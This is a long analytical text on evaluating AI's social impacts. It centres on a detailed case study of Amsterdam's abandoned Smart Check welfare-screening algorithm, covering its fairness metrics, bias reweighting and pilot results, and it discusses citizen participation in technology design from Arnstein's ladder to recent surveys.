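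Deployers can't count on developers to study these matters for them. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. They scored the detail of each evaluation from 0 to 3 on seven topics, including bias, privacy and the working conditions of data labellers. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. The comparison favours outsiders, because the researchers searched for outside studies of each topic but gave a developer zero for every topic its report left out. Still, only 8% of developers' reports mentioned the labour behind data and content moderation, which outsiders can hardly study without the company's help. One developer told the researchers that evaluations are often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required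 by regulation.

### Participation at the level of a domain

One response to a general-purpose model's lack of context is to ask the public what the model should do. Anthropic, for instance, had about 1,000 US adults vote on principles for its model. Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* that such exercises are limited by a "participatory ceiling". The company still decides what to do with the answers and has little incentive to share control. Because the model is meant for everyone, participants also have to choose between abstract principles. A teacher can say more about the risks of an AI tutor in her own classroom than about whether a model should value respect above clarity.

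Suresh and colleagues therefore propose a level of participation between the base model and individual applications, which they call the "subfloor". Each subfloor covers one domain, such as clinical care or journalism. Organisations in that domain would share data, standards, audits and perhaps an adapted model. People building a particular application would start from these and add local requirements.

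One hypothetical case is software that transcribes medical consultations. Patient organisations could pool recordings of different accents and dialects, and identify risks that matter to their members, such as those in Black maternal health. Together they could adapt a speech model and audit it. Each clinic would still test the software locally and decide with its patients and staff whether to use it. A single clinic might have too few recordings of a rare dialect to adapt and audit a model alone, and the developer of the base model might not know which errors to look for.

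The middle level could also give people bargaining power. In another hypothetical case, writers and newsrooms negotiate together over the use of their work as training data, because most of them cannot afford to sue alone.

The proposal has people participate at a level where they know the subject and can still influence more than one product. Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation, comes close to this in practice because it controls its recordings and the conditions for using them. But a domain organisation needs money, expertise and some influence over the companies whose models it uses. If a developer changes the base model, the organisation may have to repeat its audits. It may also mainly represent people who join organisations, so each clinic still has to look for those who don't.

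### Chains of components

An application often contains several AI components from different companies, and testing each one separately may not reveal how they behave together. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a workplace mental health chatbot. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." The system retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a crisis. A language model then responds as if to a crisis, and the company files a formal report about someone who may only have had a bad day.

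The language model might pass every test of how it handles a crisis, because the error arose before it received the message. A test of the whole chatbot might reveal the unnecessary report but not its cause. Neumann and Singh want auditors to trace how information changes from one component to the next, which is hard when each company can see only its own part. Their example is invented, and they don't estimate how often such failures occur. A sensible first step for a deployer is to ask each supplier what its component receives, changes and passes on.

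### Usage data as evidence of context

Developers can learn something about context from people's conversations with their models. Anthropic's *Clio* system (2024) uses AI to sort millions of conversations with Claude into clusters and summarise them, so that nobody has to read them all. It shows the most common uses and how they differ between languages. These findings can correct a developer's guesses about what people do with a model.

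Summaries of user conversations have the largest gaps where a sociotechnical analysis most needs evidence. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, explains that the system that produces them removes small clusters, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations, to protect privacy. If 40 asylum seekers had used the model to prepare for their interviews, that use could disappear from the results, even though a mistake might seriously harm one of them. Conversations also rarely show what the user did next, or how it affected someone else. Schwartz and colleagues therefore want people who know the setting to interpret usage data, but outsiders seldom can because developers rarely publish it.

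### The case for benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. Once it exists, anyone can easily run it on a new model, repeat someone else's result and compare many models at once. Local measures, like the clinic observations, are slower and harder to generalise.

Benchmark rankings can also be more dependable than the scores. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) summarises the computer scientist Moritz Hardt's argument that shared tests have driven progress in machine learning because they are open to almost anyone and their rankings often hold in other settings. When researchers recreated the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks, the models' accuracy scores changed but their ranking did not. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) similarly finds better support for conclusions about rankings than for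 conclusions about the error rates to expect on other images.

*STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for models that analyse tables containing text, estimates that two independent collections of 54 datasets would put about 7% of model pairs in a different order. With 20 models, that is about 13 of the 190 pairs. If the two best models have close scores, they may well be one of those pairs. This fits the observation in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) that modest changes to the tasks can produce a different winner.

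These results make benchmarks a good way to choose which models to try. The rail operator can't use them to decide whether to deploy any model, because that depends on the size of the gain and on who would be worse off. A ranking of models tested alone may also change once people use them. In the medical study, Command R+ named a relevant condition least often of the models when tested alone (90.8%) but most often in conversation with participants (73.2%), although the differences between models in conversation were small enough to be due to chance.

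*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that a high score can be irrelevant or misleading when a benchmark's tasks are only weakly linked to the ability they are meant to measure. This is true even if the scores are precise and repeatable.

Reading a test's logs takes little effort and helps show what a score means. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that the original evaluations on τ-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, had understated the agents' capability by about half. It also reports that some models with good scores would probably fail badly with hostile users.

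Local measures can also take little work if the analyst chooses a few that bear on the decision. The rail operator could have the software log each override and ask staff to time a sample of them. Operators that used the same definitions could compare their results, and Schwartz and colleagues recommend shared libraries of constructs for this purpose. Each operator would still need to ask its own staff and applicants what the shared list leaves out. The workshops on AI-generated images, for example, found faults that a standard scoring guide would have missed.

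## A case from start to finish: Amsterdam's welfare-screening model

Between 2019 and 2023, the city of Amsterdam developed and tested Smart Check ("Slimme Check" in Dutch), an algorithm to help decide which applications for welfare benefits to investigate. The city consulted claimants' representatives, measured bias and ran a pilot on real applications before abandoning the project. It released its code and documents, so outsiders can follow almost every step. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) reports a joint investigation of the project by journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

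### Forty years of distrust

In 1984, a divorced mother of three named Albine Grumböck learned that a neighbour who worked for the local welfare office had been secretly recording visits from a male friend. The friend might in theory have been supporting her, so the office cut her benefits. She went to court and won, but investigators kept wide powers, and people nicknamed them "toothbrush counters". Until 2007, Amsterdam officials visited every welfare applicant's home.

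Algorithms gave claimants more reasons to be suspicious. Amsterdam was one of several cities that used the Fraud Scorecard, which treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. The scorecard disappeared nationally in 2020, but Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* found that some municipalities kept using the same calculation in other software.

The worst case was the childcare benefits scandal, which became public in 2019. The national government had used an algorithm to create risk profiles and, over six years, had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. Many fell into debt, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. In February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch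 SyRI judgment* (2025), the court found that the legislation behind SyRI did not strike a fair balance between detecting fraud and protecting privacy.

In 2017, Rotterdam began using a machine-learning model to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Lighthouse Reports (2023) found that the model had 315 inputs, including age, gender and language skills. Its reporters rebuilt the model and found that it discriminated by ethnicity and gender. According to a Pulitzer Center report, Rotterdam had already suspended the model in 2021 after a critical ethical review, though later accounts often credit the reporters' investigation with ending its use.

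*Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, by van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, argues that the biases in Rotterdam's model could have been found before it went into use, and recommends examining a model's categories in light of the history of Dutch welfare. Amsterdam's team learned from this history and tried to keep sensitive categories out of its model. But the history also suggested that claimants would judge any new screening tool by the investigations it led to, and removing a category would not change those investigations.

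### What Smart Check was meant to do

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can pass it to the enforcement department. Investigators there may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced, and the investigation may delay the payment. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator, said that in those cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

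Smart Check was supposed to take over the first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought it could spare up to 125 residents from debt collection.

The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It did not use gender, nationality or age, and its designers tried to avoid proxies for them, such as postcodes. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", which largely adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so staff can see what raised a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for further investigation.

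The model had learned from about 3,400 past investigations which characteristics were associated with applications labelled "investigation-worthy". Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes two weaknesses in this training data. The city admitted that staff had applied the label subjectively. The cases were also not typical, since more than half carried the label, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in their ordinary work.

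### What each party wanted

| Party | What it wanted | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare department | Fewer needless investigations, fewer wrong payments, and a system it could show to be fair | A pilot, but not the extra 12 months of testing that the project manager, Paul de Koning, wanted |
| Caseworkers | Unknown | The model took over their first screening during the pilot |
| Data scientists | To try something innovative and remove its biases | A partial technical success that did not last |
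| Participation Council, which represented claimants | An end to the project, and attention to low benefits, paperwork and official distrust | Changes to the model, then a pilot it had opposed |
| Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city | No algorithmic risk scores for vulnerable people | A decision to stop, after the pilot |
| City councillors such as Elisabeth IJmker of the Greens | A political debate about whether to profile claimants at all | Notice of the pilot in the month it was due to start |

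The entry for caseworkers is incomplete because neither the journalists nor the city's project page, Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), reports what ordinary caseworkers thought of a tool that would replace part of their judgement. The city measured their bias, but nobody seems to have published an account of how they decided whom to suspect.

The Participation Council was an advisory body of up to 15 people, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. City staff first presented Smart Check to the council in the autumn of 2021, about two years after work on the model began. "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" said Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member. The council was still not persuaded after two more meetings, and in March 2022 it advised the city to stop the project.

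It gave three main reasons, according to Openresearch.amsterdam. The model treated age as a risk factor, which the members considered discriminatory. The model also processed a lot of personal data to find few irregularities. And the city was using algorithms on its residents without enough transparency or democratic control.

In response to the first objection, the developers removed age and other variables that might lead to discrimination, and cut the number of variables overall. In response to the second, they took more care to show that they used personal data responsibly, but every application would still go through the model. They set aside the demand to stop, so in effect the city treated a refusal as a request for improvements. The city council did not get a vote before the pilot.

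De Koning doubted that the Participation Council would ever have agreed, because there was "too much emotion in that group". He may have been right that it wouldn't have agreed, but its members had given reasons that did not depend on emotion. Officials may also misjudge what claimants will accept, since non-claimants in the US and UK surveys overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project, but none of them would have had to live with the result.

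De Zwart objected to more than the choice of variables. He argued that a model that was fair to migrants on average might still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect. He also questioned whether a city may use other people's past behaviour to judge what an applicant will do. He suggested that Amsterdam build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply.

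Even a tool meant to help people can give them reason for concern. Since 2022, the Dutch benefits agency has used an algorithm to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, and it offers them a personal adviser. More than 1,800 parents had accepted by June 2024. But the national audit office warned in 2025 that colleagues who look for fraud could read the advisers' notes, as Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reports. An analyst of any tool would have to ask who else can see its data.

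### The Participation Council's arithmetic

The Participation Council called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications are fraudulent. This figure matters more than it may seem to. Suppose that a check catches 80% of fraudulent applications and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. (Both rates are illustrative and do not describe Smart Check.) Out of 1,000 applications, 30 are fraudulent, and the check flags 24 of them. It also flags 97 of the other 970. So four out of five people it sends to the investigators have committed no fraud, although the check is right about 90% of all applications. In general,

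share of flags that are right = (p × s) / [p × s + (1 − p) × f]

where p is the share of applications with the problem, s the share of those that the check catches, and f the share of the others that it wrongly flags.

The city could reply that Smart Check wasn't looking for fraud. It predicted which applications were worth investigating, and this includes honest mistakes that affect how much someone should receive. Such applications must be at least as common as fraudulent ones. With the same two rates, the results depend heavily on how common they are:

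| Applications with the problem, out of 1,000 | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (the Participation Council's figure for fraud) | 24 | 97 | 20% |
| 100 (an assumed figure for significant errors) | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 500 (roughly as in the training data) | 400 | 50 | 89% |

The two sides were therefore judging different quantities. Dutch law makes them easy to confuse because it counts every breach of a claimant's duty to provide information as fraud. A 2024 draft letter to the city council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, says the city wants to distinguish deliberate abuse from mistakes more sharply.

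If caseworkers flagged about 7% of people, and more than half of the investigations found nothing, then fewer than 3.5% of cases ended with a finding. This is close to the Participation Council's figure, but it leaves out any errors that caseworkers missed, and the two figures may not cover exactly the same cases. Only a thorough check of a random sample of applications could have shown how common significant errors were.

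The table also shows that caseworkers' suspicions were right less than half the time. A model performing as in the second row would be about as good as they were, and one performing as in the first row would be much worse. Even a perfect model would not have answered the whole objection, because it would still have had to process every applicant's data.

### Choosing a definition of fairness

The city wanted the model to perform equally well for different groups, but "equally well" can mean several things. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the first version of the model:

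| Measure | What it asks | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | How many people in the group are flagged? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | How many people in the whole group are wrongly flagged? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Of those who need no investigation, how many are flagged? | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Of those flagged, how many need no investigation? | 39.6% | 33.3% |

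The model disadvantaged people without Dutch nationality on the first three measures, but on the last it disadvantaged Dutch people, because a larger share of the flags against them were wrong.

The city chose the false positive share. Officials had considered what a needless investigation does to people and wanted to spread that burden evenly across groups. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it mainly measured the efficiency of the predictions.

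This is a sensible reason, but the measure can hide a difference between the groups. The figures in the table imply that about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch ones needed no investigation. If the model wrongly flagged 14% of each whole group, it would pass the city's test. But among applicants who needed no investigation, it would flag 26% of the Dutch (14/53) and 35% of the non-Dutch (14/40). Whether that is fair is a question about values, and IJmker complained that the city never held a political debate on questions of this kind, such as what counts as bias and when profiling is justified.

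### The first test and the correction

The developers ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The results, in May 2022, showed that the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than people with it. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

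The city also tested its caseworkers in the same way, which few organisations do before introducing an algorithm. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. Suppose that earlier investigations found problems with 60 out of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 out of 100 Western ones. If each of the 60 counts as five-sixths of a case and each of the 40 as one and a quarter, both groups have 50 problem cases. Cases without problems are weighted up for non-Western applicants and down for Western ones. The model is then less likely to associate the characteristics of non-Western applicants with problems. These numbers are invented, but the city adjusted its weights in these directions.

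The correction made the false positive share, the measure the city had chosen, almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the developers had corrected only for nationality. Full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and that gap widened. The gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also widened.

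Lighthouse Reports describes such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed, which slightly overstates the case. The arithmetic behind the COMPAS dispute rules out equality on every measure at once, but a better model may still narrow several gaps together. De Zwart's warning about groups within groups was more accurate. The city had tested for some characteristics but not for others, such as parenthood.

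### The pilot

The city says the pilot ran from April to August 2023, but Lighthouse Reports says it began in June. The model scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation.

The bias came back in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others. Nobody has fully explained why, but with so few applications, some of the difference may have been chance. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, a rate about 22% higher. Even if it treated men and women alike, a gap that large would occur by chance more than one time in ten. This fits with the city's own bias analysis, which was inconclusive. But the city had promised to prevent discrimination, and it could not use an inconclusive result to show that it had.

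The sources disagree about how well the model otherwise performed. According to Openresearch.amsterdam's summary, the city's final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and that false positives had decreased. The journalists report that it flagged more people than before and was no better than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved scrutiny.

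The journalists' version is better supported. They published figures for the pilot, which the city had calculated for them, while the project page gives only a conclusion. They also explain the extra flags. The model had learned from cases of which more than half were worth investigating, so a threshold that suited those cases was probably too low for ordinary applicants. The last row of the table of flags above shows how good a model can look on such data. A higher threshold would have flagged fewer people, but it might not have removed the bias.

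Both versions warrant caution. The city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results when it reran the analysis for the journalists. It is also unclear what the model was compared with. The Pulitzer Center article says a human reviewed each application at the same time, but Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the caseworkers' screening altogether, which would have left only earlier figures for comparison.

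The two accounts may also measure different things. According to the city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, an enforcement officer would check each flag before a colleague began a full investigation. If these officers dismissed many of the flags, the model could have flagged more people while fewer went through a needless investigation. This is only a guess, and testing it would require the full evaluation, with its definitions and counts.

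The register entry would mislead most readers. It gives September 2023 as the end date and marks the algorithm as out of use, but its text, last changed in September 2025, still describes the pilot as under way. According to the text, the model chooses cases better than staff do and treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. Those were the hopes before the pilot, and the entry does not mention what happened next.

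### How the project ended

In early November 2023, de Zwart formally advised the city to stop. He argued that the algorithm would unavoidably risk automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it to be useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not be sure of preventing unintended discrimination.

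The evaluation went to a committee of the city council in February 2024. Two parties, GroenLinks and D66, asked for a technical session, which took place in March. On 17 April, the councillors agreed with the alderman's decision and ruled out any further development.

The city council had already abolished the Participation Council on 24 January because, according to its decision, an evaluation had found that the system was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The city would consult organisations that represent claimants while it prepared a replacement. The decision does not link the abolition to Smart Check.

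The Participation Council had called the model discriminatory and disproportionate, and had questioned the city's right to use it. The alderman stopped because of discrimination, which was only one of these three objections. If the pilot had shown equal error rates, the city might well have continued, leaving the other two objections unanswered.

The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. At the projected savings of €2.4 million a year, the project would have paid for itself in about three months, but the projection assumed the model would clearly outperform caseworkers. IJmker recalled discussing with a colleague how else the city could have spent the money, for example on more staff to have personal contact with residents.

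### In the city's defence

Amsterdam did much of what critics of algorithms ask for. It tested the model for bias before launch, compared it against its own staff, gave journalists the code and stopped when it could not rule out discrimination. By contrast, Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias. It would be a poor outcome if the criticism of Amsterdam led other cities to decide that they are safer not testing for bias.

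Stopping also meant returning to screening by caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, said this was "a bit like no decision". Van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated, and said that the Participation Council had always maintained this, but she did not think it was a reason to add an algorithm.

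The city executive had made a similar defence in an October 2023 letter to its audit office (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen*, 2023). It wrote that bias is at least as hard to detect in human decisions as in an algorithm, and that a well-designed algorithm can reduce bias. It opposed a ban but agreed that high-risk algorithms should need its approval. By contrast, Amnesty International wants the law to prohibit governments from using risk-profiling algorithms, and wants public bodies to stop using them before such a ban takes effect (van Trigt, *Amnesty International*, 2026).

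A ban would remove one source of discrimination but leave the caseworkers' bias unchanged. Human bias can also stay hidden for a long time. In October 2026, Dutch media revealed that the fraud unit of the national benefits agency UWV fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the agency's board had held the internal analysis since the previous December.

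The defence is weaker if the city does nothing with what it learned about its caseworkers. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times. In the 2024 draft letter, Gemeente Amsterdam proposes a more useful step, which is to try random checks alongside those prompted by suspicion. When caseworkers investigate only the people they suspect, nobody learns how many errors the others make. Random checks would show this, and whether suspicion falls unfairly on some groups. If the city had carried them out in 2019, they would also have given Smart Check's developers a realistic set of cases to learn from. But each random check means investigating someone nobody suspects, so the city would again have to ask claimants whether they would accept it.

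## Whether consulting people changes the decision

Amsterdam's Participation Council could advise the city to drop Smart Check but could not force it to. Other consultations give people a share of the decision, or even a veto. Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) provides the best-known scheme for distinguishing them. Arnstein had advised the US housing department on Model Cities, a federal programme for rebuilding poor neighbourhoods. She defined participation as a redistribution of power, and ranked the ways officials involved residents according to how much say each gave them over the final plan.

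| Rung | What happens | Arnstein's example |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Residents run a programme and deal directly with its funders | A development council in Harlem, with an all-local board, managed a metal foundry |
| 7. Delegated power | Residents have the majority of votes on a plan | A New Haven neighbourhood held 11 of 21 seats and received $110,000 of the city's $117,000 planning grant |
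| 6. Partnership | Both sides share decisions under rules that neither can change alone | Philadelphia residents won 5 of 11 seats and the right to hold back a plan until the two sides had settled their differences |
| 5. Placation | Residents advise and officials decide | Officials put a few hand-picked poor people on a board where others could outvote them |
| 4. Consultation | Officials ask for opinions without promising to use them | Officials asked a hostile crowd to raise their hands for or against a health clinic |
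| 3. Informing | Officials explain what they have decided | Residents of Providence accepted a technical account of why the white district would get four of six playgrounds |
| 2. Therapy | Officials treat the residents as the problem | A father complained that a hospital had sent his dying baby home, and officials invited him to child-care sessions |
| 1. Manipulation | Officials use residents' names to support a plan | Residents signed up for a new centre that only sent people back to the old queues |

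Arnstein called the two lowest rungs of her ladder "nonparticipation", the next three "tokenism" and the top three "citizen power". She meant the ladder to be provocative. By her count, only about 15 of the first 75 Model Cities shared power with residents to a significant degree, and in all but one of these, angry residents had demanded it. She doesn't explain how she made the count, but she knew the programme from the inside.

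Consultation is a low rung, but it can still change a decision. Local stores in Denver overcharged poor residents, and planners thought the residents needed lessons in how to shop. The residents pointed out that these stores gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques, so the planners agreed to set up credit institutions instead. This worked because the planners were willing to learn, and the residents could have done nothing if the planners had ignored them.

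People also need to know what they could ask for. In survey after survey, poor mothers said they most wanted playgrounds. Arnstein thought many would have answered differently if they had known that free health insurance was an option.

Arnstein acknowledged that neither officials nor residents are a single bloc, and that a realistic ladder of participation might have 150 rungs. The top rung is not always the right one, because a neighbourhood board with full control can neglect a minority of its residents, and that minority would then need protection from the board.

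### Bargaining over technology in Scandinavia

Scandinavian unions tried to use workers' power to influence the design of computer systems. In the early 1970s the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with Norway's largest union, the Iron and Metal Workers, to study planning and data processing from the employees' side. Nygaard and Terje Bergo (1975), in *The Trade Unions*, describe this as the first major research project in Norway that a union had conducted without employers. The union wanted its members to understand the technology well enough to negotiate over it, whereas Mumford's clients in Britain had often hoped that participation would make staff accept a new system.

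*The Collective Resource Approach* (Kraft and Bansler, 1992) explains the case for a union forming its own study group alongside the official project group, bringing in outside experts, and taking its own proposals to the negotiations. The concern is that workers whom managers appoint to the official group tend to become "hostages" without real influence.

Swedish law gave this approach some support. The Codetermination Act of 1976 entitled employees to take part in company decisions, and a tax on employers paid for a research centre that worked with the unions (Lundin, 2011, *Designing Democracy*). The centre hosted the best-known of the projects, UTOPIA, which ran from 1981 to 1986. Its members, about 15 computer scientists, printers and others, designed a newspaper layout system that would preserve printers' skills. In 1983 they published a list of requirements for new technology, which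 workers then used in collective bargaining.

The first test was at the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet. The newspaper bought the equipment, but its managers refused to adopt the new way of organising the work and the journalists' union also opposed it, so the designers had to give up that half of the plan. Kraft and Bansler conclude from this and other studies that the approach had little effect on everyday practice in Scandinavian workplaces. Local unions lacked time and expertise, often joined after managers had made the main decisions, and were used to cooperating with employers.

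Lundin is more positive, and cites an observer who noted in 1990 that Swedish printers had kept their occupations much more than British and American printers had. But Swedish unions were stronger in general, so UTOPIA may have had little to do with it. The requirements list was more clearly useful, because a union could bring it to a negotiation that the employer had to attend.

### How often participation carries power

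Most participation in AI projects is much weaker than this. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023) examined 80 papers that reported using participatory methods to design an AI system, and interviewed 12 people who had worked on such projects.

| What happened in the project | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Participants influenced the user interface | 80 |
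| Project leaders chose the participants | 74 |
| Researchers met the same participants more than once | 18 |
| Participants helped to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Participants had a say in the model, such as its features or decision thresholds | 8 |
| Community members took part from start to finish | 3 |
| Participants could rule out AI | 0 |

One interviewee admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but thought this better than nothing. The zero in the last row is partly due to how the researchers chose the papers. A team that dropped its AI system after talking to people would have had no system to describe, so its paper would probably not have qualified. The other rows, which do not have this problem, show that participants mostly commented on projects whose purpose others had settled.

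Companies have less reason than academic researchers to experiment with participation. For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) read 56 guidance documents from 29 public bodies, civil society groups and international organisations. Twenty-six of the 29 recommended involving stakeholders to rebalance power over decisions. The researchers then surveyed 130 developers, mostly about one system each had worked on, and interviewed ten of them.

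| Reason for involving stakeholders | Developers who gave it |
|---|---|
| To understand their needs | 58% |
| To make the system easier to use | 48% |
| To meet customers' expectations | 41% |
| To meet legal requirements | 28% |
| To increase public trust | 14% |
| To give agency to the people affected | 11% |

The developers' choice of participants fits these reasons. Typical end users had been involved by 58% of developers, domain experts by 23%, affected people who did not use the system by 11%, and the general public by 4%. Yet 32% said that their system affected non-users, and 28% that it affected the public. Developers who expected their system to affect a group were not significantly more likely to involve that group, but there were so few cases of involvement that the test could have missed a modest difference.

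Most outside involvement was prototype or usability testing, done after the developers had already fixed the system's main purpose. None of the ten interviewees had worked out that purpose with users or affected people. Eight said that what they learned from stakeholders could conflict with their company's commercial interests. One had warned managers about serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that the managers worried mainly about bad press.

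The survey relied on developers' reports of their own work, and most respondents came from an online panel. Kallina and colleagues suspect that the study attracted people who were already interested in involving stakeholders. If so, ordinary practice is probably even weaker than the survey found.

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), a map of 131 participatory AI projects around the world, gives a more encouraging picture. It classes 39 projects as community-led and only six as public consultation. People helped define the problem in 85 projects, but helped develop the model in only nine. The results differ from those of the other studies because the map includes a project only if public documents describe a way for people to influence decisions, which excludes most of the weak consultations that the other studies counted. The map also relies mainly on sources in English and German, and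 Mushkani warns against treating it as a census. It shows that people can help decide what an AI system is for, and gives others examples to copy, but it cannot show how often this happens.

### The legibility trap

Critics have complained about weak participation since Arnstein, and agencies have responded with more meetings, guidelines and reports. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, offer an explanation of why so little changes. They borrow from the political scientist James Scott, who argued that states simplify society into categories that officials can administer, which makes it "legible" to them. The "legibility trap" has three parts:

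- An agency can account only for the participation it has recorded.
- It fixes the categories for the record in advance, such as the number of meetings held or the themes of the feedback.
- The objections that would constrain it most, such as a demand not to build the system, fit none of these categories.

A complaint about data security therefore enters the record and gets a response, while an objection to the whole system is left out. This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith, and better facilitators would not prevent it, because the categories were set before the meeting. Pandey and Saxena add that repeatedly asking people to testify without answering them is itself harmful, because it wears down their capacity to take part in politics.

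Their evidence is a close reading of 22 documents on three American cases. For each document, they noted whose voice appeared and where, which words described the public's contribution and the agency's decision, and what people had said elsewhere that the document left out.

Since August 2016, child-welfare hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide whether to investigate families reported for possible abuse or neglect. The tool gives each reported family a risk score. A county information sheet calls community engagement "a priority" and mentions six meetings about the project. According to the county's process evaluation, the people consulted were staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Pandey and Saxena found no affected family listed as a participant in any of the documents, and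 no response to the objection that the tool treats signs of poverty as signs of danger to a child.

The county has a serious defence. It commissioned an outside ethical review, which concluded that failing to use the most accurate available predictor would itself raise significant ethical issues. An impact evaluation for the county by Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince (2019) found that after the county introduced the tool, staff identified somewhat more of the children who turned out to need help, and the gap in case openings between Black and white children narrowed. It did not find that screeners' decisions had become more consistent. The county also stresses that the tool advises staff, who make the decision.

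Research on the staff supports this last point. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) estimated that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in the rate of investigation, and that the workers' decisions reduced it to 9%. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a period when a technical fault produced some wrong scores, and found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. The 20% figure is hypothetical, since the tool never decided alone, and a smaller disparity does not prove that each decision was better. But together the studies suggest that staff used their discretion sensibly. Staff could correct the tool one case at a time, but families had no comparable way to influence the score or the decision to use one.

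Detroit's Project Green Light streams video from cameras at local businesses to the police. In 2017 the police department signed a contract for facial recognition software without asking the public or the city council. Civil rights groups campaigned against it for years. When the council considered extending the contract in September 2020, the organiser Tawana Petty told councillors that Detroit was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while predominantly white cities were banning it. One councillor replied that victims of crime wanted every available tool, and the council approved the extension. Pandey and Saxena argue that the exchange turned an objection to racial surveillance into one preference among others, which the council could then outweigh.

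The campaign did lead to an ordinance in 2021 that requires a public hearing and a council vote before the city adopts new surveillance technology. But the ordinance makes an exception for "exigent circumstances", and Petty objected that the police could decide which circumstances qualified.

Oakland, California, is the partial exception. After a campaign against a surveillance centre at its port, the city set up a Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016. A later ordinance requires city departments to get the city council's approval before acquiring surveillance technology. Before it votes, the council must consider the commission's recommendation and find that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs.

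Pandey and Saxena identify four features that the other cases lacked. The law provided for a binding refusal before any particular dispute arose. The commission was independent of the police. The department that wanted the technology bore the burden of proof, and it had to report every year on how the technology was used. Even so, a campaign group sued in 2021 because the police and the city attorney had not given the commission documents it had asked for. The commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff and could hardly force a police department to comply.

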